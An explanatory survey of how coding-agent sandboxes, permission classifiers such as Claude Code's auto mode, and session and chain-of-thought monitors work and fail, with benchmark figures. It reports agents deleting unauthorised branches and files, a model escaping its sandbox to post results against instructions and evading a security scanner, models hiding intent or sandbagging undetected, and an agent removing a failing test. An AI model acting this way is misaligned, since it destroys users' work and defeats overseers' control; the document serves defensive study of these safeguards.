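Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it, and it isn't available on native Windows. Codex uses one by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. Cursor also has a sandbox for terminal commands. Once the sandboxes are on, their limits are similar:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable folders | The working folder, a temporary folder for the user, and folders the user adds | The workspace, which includes `/tmp` | The workspace and temporary folders |
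| Network | No hosts allowed at first; a new host normally needs approval | Off | Blocked until the user's settings open it |
| Protected inside the project | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration | All of `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Cursor's sensitive settings, `.vscode`, and Git's hooks and configuration |

Codex keeps the whole `.git` folder read-only, so a mistaken deletion inside the sandbox can't destroy the project's stored history. However, the agent can't make an ordinary commit without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can change how Git behaves, which lets the agent commit but leaves the stored file contents open to mistaken deletion.

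Cursor nearly meets NVIDIA's configuration control. It always protects certain settings files, whatever the user's sandbox configuration, but leaves its folders for rules, skills and subagents writable. NVIDIA wants such files protected because they can shape the agent's later behaviour.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost all files on the computer, including those that hold passwords. The network limit is the main barrier to a command sending those files elsewhere, so Anthropic considers both file and network limits necessary. Users can list credential files that sandboxed commands may not read, but Claude Code has no built-in list.

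Text rules can still decide whether the process limits apply. As of May 2026, commands on a user's allowlist in Cursor ran immediately and outside the sandbox, so adding a command to avoid a prompt also removed the limits on what it could do. In Claude Code, an ordinary allow rule doesn't take a command out of the sandbox on its first attempt. But if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless `failIfUnavailable` is set to true, in which case the program exits.

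Sandboxes also block legitimate work. Docker doesn't run in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients can't connect from it, even to a host the user has allowed, because they don't use the proxy that carries permitted traffic. The user can exempt such a command with a text pattern, but the command then runs with the user's full access. When access to one more folder or host is enough, the user can allow just that and keep the other limits in place.

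The sandbox would have limited the damage in the accident of December 2025, in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, but would not have prevented all of it. The kernel would have refused to delete most of the home directory, but if the repository was inside that directory, as repositories usually are, `rm` could still have deleted the repository's contents. For such cases, Claude Code still checks the text of commands. When it recognises an `rm` command aimed at a critical path, it applies the normal permission rules even if the user has chosen to approve sandboxed commands automatically.

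### Limits that belong to single tools

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested where the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI enforce their limits. They ran each agent in a container and replaced its model with a script that issued tool calls, so the results show what the harness blocks regardless of which calls a model might make.

The tested harnesses enforced limits per tool, not per process. A harness's file tool or web tool might check a path or an address, but its shell tool didn't apply the same check. This result comes from the mode that bypasses approvals and sandboxing. In the default mode, Codex used a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asked for approval. The result is still relevant to daily use because many users turn approval prompts off.

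Li and colleagues also found that a harness can lose track of its own processes. In all five runs of one test, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. A guard that relies on the list would treat the task as finished, but a sandbox's limits don't depend on the list and apply until the process ends.

Claude Code's sandbox covers the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, but not the file tools, web tools, hooks or local helper servers. A setting that stops a shell command from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the Read tool from reading it. Anthropic also offers container and virtual machine options that put the whole process behind one boundary.

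### The Terok environment

In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) build such a boundary around the entire agent. They want agents to work for long periods without asking for approval, so they treat the agent and its code as untrusted and trust only the host, its kernel and the software that isolates the agent.

At first they expected a container to be enough. They added three more safeguards when they realised that an agent in a container can still use the network, the project's shared repository and the user's credentials:

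1. The agent runs in its own container, with no administrator rights on the host. An experimental option uses a micro-VM.
2. A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the user has allowed the destination.
3. The agent commits its work to a separate copy of the Git repository, and the user decides what to forward to the shared one.
4. A vault outside the container keeps passwords and access keys, and inserts them into requests as they leave.

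The separate repository limits the damage an agent can do to a project it is supposed to change. If the agent deletes the source code and commits the result, the shared version remains intact until the user forwards the commit. By contrast, Docker's sandboxes let the agent edit the user's working files directly by default, so a deletion takes effect immediately.

The user has to notice a harmful change before forwarding it, and Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this isn't trivial. They argue that reviewing finished work still takes less effort than approving every step. They present a design and its implementation, but no measurements of how many harmful changes reviewers catch.

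### ShellPlan: checking and running the same plan

A sandbox limits a command's effects without interpreting its text. In *ParseGap*, a preprint from Fudan University, Li (2026) proposes an intermediate approach called ShellPlan, which reads the text but never passes it to a shell. Li also tested eight production coding agents and found that, in all of them, the effect of running a command could differ from the text a guard had approved.

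Suppose the agent requests `grep -rn TODO "$DIR" | sort`, which searches a folder for unfinished work and sorts the results. ShellPlan handles the command as follows:

1. It parses the line into a plan with two commands, `grep` and `sort`, and a connection between them. If the line uses a shell feature outside ShellPlan's restricted subset, a person has to decide.
2. It checks both programs against the owner's policy and their options against a specification of what each utility may do. It refuses to run any option that isn't in the specification.
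3. It fills in the value of `DIR` itself and checks the resulting arguments again.
4. It starts `grep` and `sort` directly, through the same kernel call that a shell would use.

ShellPlan has the variable's value before its last check, unlike a guard at the tool call. Li proves that every process ShellPlan starts directly is either part of the checked plan or one of ShellPlan's few fixed, read-only checks.

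The proof doesn't cover everything those processes do. A further result limits their effects, but it covers only 20 utilities and assumes they behave as specified. It doesn't cover commands such as `pytest`, `make` and `npm`, because they run code from the project. ShellPlan can allow these commands if the owner does, but a sandbox then has to contain their effects. ShellPlan leaves any existing sandbox in place.

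To measure how much ShellPlan hinders harmless work, Li gave each of ten models ten harmless tasks. Six were standard development tasks, and in the other four Li deliberately requested shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. No one was available to approve commands, so any that ShellPlan would have referred to a person failed.

| Tasks completed | No guard | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks, six frontier models | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
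| Tasks with unsupported features, six frontier models | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| All tasks, four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Total | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The smaller models accounted for 15 of the 19 lost tasks. The frontier models, the most capable in the test, usually found a simpler command that ShellPlan accepted. In a parallel set of 90 runs designed to cause harm, 62 succeeded without a guard and none with ShellPlan. A language model acting as the guard allowed 6 of the 90 harmful runs and let agents complete 87 of the harmless tasks, but it took a median of about six seconds per task, compared with about one millisecond for ShellPlan.

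In real projects, how often ShellPlan refers read-only commands to a person depends on how the agent writes them. Li replayed recorded sessions and found that ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection and none of 108 in another. Every command in the second collection began with `cd`, which ShellPlan doesn't support. That fault looks fixable, since ShellPlan could track the current folder, but the version Li tested would have referred all of those commands to a person.

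### Permitted files and valid credentials

A sandbox that lets an agent write to a project allows both `rm -rf dist` and `rm -rf src`, because each runs a permitted program on permitted files. The first deletes a build that the user can recreate, but the second may delete a day's uncommitted work. The owner can make `src` read-only, but then the agent can't do most of its job. A text-level guard can at least prompt the user before `src` is deleted, and a snapshot can restore it.

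An agent with credentials can also do damage on other people's machines. If a user has allowed connections to a hosting provider, a network limit won't block a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's production database. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host's name, not the contents of encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a request to list databases from a request to delete one.

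This risk remains even when the credential is hidden. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder key and insert the real one as the request leaves, much like Terok's vault. This protects the key from theft, but the service still accepts the request as the user's own. A read-only key, or one that works only on a test database, is safer because the provider enforces the limit on its own servers.

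Some tasks need the stronger key. If a user asks an agent to remove an old test database, the agent needs a key that can delete databases, and that key may also be able to delete the one customers use. The two requests can come from the same program, go to the same host and carry the same key, and differ only in the database name. A guard can distinguish the permitted deletion from the mistaken one only if it also has the user's instructions.

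## Judging authorisation and intent

Some guards receive the user's instructions along with the command, so they can check whether the user authorised an action, explicitly or by clear implication, instead of judging the action only by how dangerous it is. Other monitors also read the agent's reasoning to find out what the agent is trying to achieve.

### One branch deletion under three requests

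A command raises four separate questions, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What is in the command's text? | The tool call |
| What will the command do? | The text and the state of the computer, or a trial run |
| Did the user authorise it? | The user's messages and standing rules |
| What is the agent trying to achieve? | The agent's reasoning and its other actions |

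An agent might request `git push origin --delete login-old`. This deletes the branch `login-old`, a separate line of work in a project, from the server that a team shares. Whether the command should run depends on the user's request:

| The user's request | Status of the deletion |
|---|---|
| "Delete `login-old` from the server. We merged it last week." | Authorised |
| "Clean up my old branches." | Overreach: the user may have meant only branches on their own computer, and this one may belong to a colleague |
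| "Clean up my local branches, but leave the server alone." | Forbidden |

The command text and its effect are identical in all three cases, and the agent's intent may be too, since it could be trying to tidy up the project each time. Only the authorisation differs. A guard that checks only the command must treat all three cases the same way, so it either blocks a deletion the user asked for or allows one the user ruled out.

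*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents go beyond harmless requests, treats overreach as a problem of authorisation, not capability. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. A cautious agent removes only the obvious trash and asks about the rest, while an overeager agent also deletes `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the production passwords.

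Users rarely list everything an agent must not touch, but it helps when they do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Claude Code's rate of overreach in tests rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent when an explicit statement of scope was removed from the request. The survey suggests that the agent was relying on that statement rather than inferring the limits from the task.

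### How auto mode reviews a command

Claude Code's auto mode is an attempt to judge authorisation without asking the user. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, a tool call goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code applies its permission rules. Tools that only read, such as file search, run at once, and so do calls that match the user's narrower allow rules.
2. File edits inside the project run without further review, on the grounds that the user can inspect them through version control.
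3. A classifier, which is a language model with instructions for this one task, reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the start of a subagent.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the call, it receives the same input again in the second stage and is instructed to reason before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so few incur the delay and cost of the second.

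When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if it is unattended.

The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, a few exceptions, and what to treat as trusted, which by default is only the current repository. Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, Anthropic says that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and that a question such as "can we fix this?" isn't an instruction to act. Under these rules, the classifier should allow the deletion of `login-old` only when the user has named that branch.

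### What the classifier doesn't read

Claude Code passes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to the classifier after removing the agent's prose and the tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that a branch is definitely its own, and a classifier that read this might treat the claim as true. Tool results are a risk because they can contain text from outsiders, such as instructions planted in a web page.

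The drawback is that the classifier can't check where the agent got a name. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or invented it. In the branch example, the agent may have looked up who created `login-old`, but the classifier would receive only the lookup command, not its output.

Authorisation is also harder to judge for subagents, because their instructions come from the main agent. If a classifier monitors only the subagent, those instructions look like a user's request and everything in them appears authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, but by then the actions have already happened, so it can only attach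 a warning.

### Screening for planted instructions

The agent itself still reads tool results, so a separate filter scans them first for instructions that try to redirect it. If the filter finds any, it adds a warning that the text is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request. To succeed, planted instructions have to get past this filter, influence the agent, and lead to a tool call that the classifier accepts.

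For its August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic commissioned a test of this defence from a company called Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with every model working through the same browser tools:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
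| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The result for Claude is good, but it is weak evidence that auto mode helps. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09 per cent is about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly every attack without a classifier. The drop for Codex, from 137 successful attacks to 42, is better evidence that automatic review can help.

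The comparison between companies needs more caution. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published. The scenarios also used a browser, so the rates may not apply to shell commands.

### Results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three collections. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second contained 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

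| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent corresponds to 9 misses in 52. Anthropic gives no margin of error, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The collection leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may have been harder for the classifier to recognise too.

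In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission for the action. For example, a user had written "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push that overwrites history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Better predictions of what `git push --force` does would not have prevented these errors, because they concern authorisation. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

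The practical effect of these rates depends on how rare harmful actions are. If 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, the classifier can be expected to

- catch 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8 harmful actions and miss about 2;
- block 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones.

The first stage alone would catch about 9 harmful actions but block some 850 harmless ones. The second stage would remove about 800 of these false alarms but miss one more harmful action. About five of every six remaining blocks would be mistaken, but these roughly 40 false alarms are tolerable because the agent normally receives the reason for the block and finds another way without interrupting the user.

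Anthropic's August article reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal by the classifier, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. However, at a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10 per cent chance of at least one refusal. To support its interpretation, Anthropic would also need to report how many refusals were correct.

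### Fewer misses without the user's messages

When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier performed worse on the overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer text was harder to read and let the agent's account influence the decision.

Of the three versions, the one that received only the tool calls had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A classifier that doesn't receive the user's request can reduce its misses only by blocking more of the commands that look dangerous. It would block the deletion of `login-old` whether the user had said "leave the server alone" or "delete `login-old` from the server".

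Anthropic doesn't publish the rates for these versions, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. The trade-off still matters when interpreting any test of a guard that sees only commands, such as the classifiers in the section on a command's effect. If no user would request any command in the harmful set, more suspicious guards score better, and the test doesn't measure the harm done by ignoring the user.

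*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, provides some evidence that auto mode relies heavily on the user's words. The researchers had Claude Code propose particular tool calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. Auto mode allowed every call they presented when the user's input contained the instruction to make it. This is the right behaviour if the user understands the command, but it doesn't protect someone who pastes an instruction without understanding what it will do.

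### Changes since March

Auto mode began as a research preview for Claude Team users, announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

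The classifier now receives some facts about the project that it lacked in March. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, it receives the repository's current status. Before a push or a pull request, it receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. This makes hiding tool results less of a problem, because the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of these facts. Anthropic doesn't list branch ownership among them, so the `login-old` case may be as hard as before.

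Anthropic has also set some prohibitions that users can't lift in conversation. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions of this kind, as well as weaker blocks that a developer's allow rule can override. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in managed settings, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

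Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The classifier also improved on the attacks Anthropic had never received, which suggests that the changes help beyond the examples it had been given.

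The August article doesn't update the 17 per cent miss rate reported in March for real overreaching actions. Its 7 per cent figure comes from deliberate attacks, and the classifier's 11 per cent miss rate in the study with 1,053 testers comes from commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

### The AmPermBench test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests whose limits are easy to misread. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many targets they could cover and how serious a mistake would be.

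Ji and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent in containers, using requests that each have a fixed list of permitted targets. "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, permits cancelling `job-dev-4812-a` but not the similarly named `job-dev-4812-s`. Another Claude model then compared each of the agent's 253 changes with the list for that request. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

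| Task | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 |
| Remove stored files | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 |
| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81.0 per cent. Of these misses, 51 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The test's lists of jobs and stored files were in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it edited the lists directly because that was the tool available, not because it was trying to avoid review.

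Real projects can also contain files that control a running system. Anthropic's argument that users can review edits later is weaker for these files, because a change may take effect before anyone looks at the project's history. Auto mode offers some protection, since it doesn't automatically approve writes to paths on Anthropic's protected list.

File edits explain only part of the result. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3 per cent) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9 per cent). It missed 17 of 22 branch deletions, all of which went through Git commands, even though Anthropic uses this kind of request to illustrate what auto mode should block.

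Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier responds more to the size of an operation than to its targets. It was more likely to flag a command that deleted several branches from the server than one that deleted a single branch without the user's authorisation. To detect the second kind of mistake, it would need information about whose branch it was, which was in the tool results that auto mode removes.

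The gate made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed. The agent finished 38 of the 128 tasks safely without permission checks and 42 with auto mode. Each request ran only once in each mode, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Why 81 and 17 per cent are not comparable

Anthropic's 17 per cent figure comes from real work in which Claude occasionally went too far and somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the agent's changes were unauthorised. They also counted file edits, and they judged authorisation against a strict list of targets, whereas Anthropic relied on employees' reactions. Ji and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two rates.

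The same classifier could produce both figures. If it missed 5 per cent of clear cases and 70 per cent of borderline ones, a collection with 18 per cent borderline cases would give a miss rate of

0.82 × 5 + 0.18 × 70 ≈ 17 per cent,

while a collection made up entirely of borderline cases would give 70 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show why an owner needs to know how often the agent receives vague requests. Someone who writes "clean up the old jobs" several times a day on a shared cluster should expect more misses than Anthropic's figure suggests. Naming the jobs makes the request clearer, although AmPermBench found no consistent improvement in the classifier's miss rate with more specific wording.

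### Requested commands with unrequested effects

A user can authorise a command without authorising everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to update a database by running `make migrate`. The agent runs the command, which also deletes three tables. Because the command matches the request, a classifier that compares the two has no basis for flagging it.

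The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network off before deciding whether to allow it. It records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In the migration example, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

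To test what information matters, Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. The approving model received different information in each version of the test:

| Information for the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
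| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

More conversation made the model more likely to judge a command harmful but didn't help it tell the twins apart. Given the observed effects, it could tell them apart from the command alone, without the conversation. A guard may still need the user's request in other cases, because the hidden damage in these tasks was always something no user would want. The deletion of `login-old`, for example, has the same effect under all three requests, so a report of its effects can't settle whether it should run. Caper also couldn't test the deletion in advance, because the branch is on a server and the trial has no network.

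With observed effects, adding the conversation raised the number of harmed tasks from one to eight. Each task ran only once, so part of the increase may be chance. The model may also have treated the request to run the tool as permission for the damage, the same error Anthropic found in its own classifier.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code. Harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9 per cent with Caper. Both setups used GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The test therefore compares the two designs, and the 62.7 per cent figure doesn't measure auto mode's miss rate with Anthropic's models.

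### Monitors that read the whole session

A guard that checks one command at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists a failure of this kind, in which tool calls that are harmless individually expose private data when combined. In a more ordinary case, an agent asked to fix a login error may gradually overstep its task by rewriting neighbouring code and then the tests, though no single step looks dangerous.

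Apollo Research's *Watcher* describes a product that uses two kinds of monitor. Blocking monitors check single actions that could do irreversible harm. Trailing monitors periodically read a stretch of the session and score it from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of failure, including scope overreach and claims of success without testing. If a score is too high, Watcher can send the agent a reminder, for example that the user asked only for a login fix.

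Watcher and auto mode take opposite approaches to context. For difficult cases, Watcher's blocking monitor reads more of the transcript, along with the user's recent decisions. This helps if the user has explained a preference, but Anthropic's misses show that a model can wrongly treat an earlier approval as covering a later action. Apollo recommends using monitors from a different company than the agent, because it has found that different models miss different things. Apollo publishes no error rates for Watcher, so there is no way to tell which approach makes fewer mistakes.

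| Monitor | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | User messages, tool calls and selected project facts | Block one action |
| Watcher's blocking monitors | The action and, in difficult cases, more of the session | Block one action or ask the user |
| Watcher's trailing monitors | A stretch of the session | Send the agent a reminder |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | The whole session | Pause the session and alert the user |

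OpenAI built its monitor after problems with an internal model that could work for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which the user told the model to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, so the model got around its sandbox and published them there. Submitting results is a normal step in such a project, and only the user's instruction made it unauthorised.

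In another run, the model worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can stop the session when the agent seems to be bypassing a user's limit, and the user can then inspect the session and let it continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. It gives no counts but describes three of the misses, all of which it judged minor. In one, the model ran `kill -9 -1`, which tries to end every process the user is allowed to stop, but the command timed out without taking effect. A single text rule would have recognised this command, so a session monitor works better alongside checks on individual commands than in place of them.

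### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads these steps may find a plan before the agent runs any command to carry it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

The method depends on the model writing down what influences its actions, and training can make it less likely to do so. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised a model for thoughts about cheating on its tasks. Most of the cheating continued, but the model stopped revealing its intent. In July 2025, around forty researchers from several organisations described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety, according to TNW (2026).

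OpenAI later tested whether models can control their chain of thought when asked to, and concluded at the time that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring. Its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, gives more reason for concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

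OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This result is difficult to interpret alongside the earlier findings because, if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

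The decline also appears outside tests of deliberate evasion. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports decreases in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a substantial decrease from earlier models.

The cause is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new design in which part of the reasoning isn't in ordinary language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the original report about this design for causing undue alarm. OpenAI still monitors full sessions inside the company, including the chain of thought, and has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

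### Does a guard need to know the agent's intent?

Anthropic's description of auto mode contains a strong argument that a guard doesn't need to determine why an agent issued a command. An agent may take a dangerous action because it is too eager to help, because it misjudges what a command will affect, because planted instructions have redirected it, or because it has a goal of its own. The guard should block the action in every case, so it can base its decision on the command's effect and what the user authorised.

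Knowing an agent's intent can mislead a guard. One agent ran `rm -rf ~` to remove a stray folder, and a guard that knew of this harmless aim could have approved the command, even though it targets the user's entire home directory.

The argument for judging commands without reading the agent's reasoning is weaker for long tasks. An agent told to make a test suite pass may remove a test it can't satisfy. This can look authorised, because the edit is inside the project, the user asked for passing tests, and the next command is an ordinary `pytest`. If the agent's reasoning includes a plan to remove the test because the code is still broken, a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the problem when the commands don't show it. Anthropic accepts this point and describes action checks and reasoning monitors as complementary.

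Intent also matters after a refusal. An agent that made an honest mistake can usually continue once it is told why the command was refused. If its reasoning shows that it is looking for a way around the refusal, a second explanation is unlikely to help, and a person should review the session before it continues.

A workable arrangement uses the agent's reasoning as evidence against an action but never in its favour. The gate approves or blocks each command based on its effect and the user's authorisation, without reading the agent's explanation. A separate monitor reads the reasoning and can pause the session. The agent then can't get a command approved by explaining it persuasively, and the gate works just as well if the reasoning becomes less informative. The drawback is more false alarms, because the monitor may pause a session over a plan that the agent would have dropped.

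In the branch example, the agent might note that the user wanted the server left alone but that `login-old` looks abandoned. The gate should refuse the deletion whether or not the agent wrote that down. The note gives the monitor good reason to pause the session, but with a model like Astra, its absence is only weak evidence that the agent is following its instructions.
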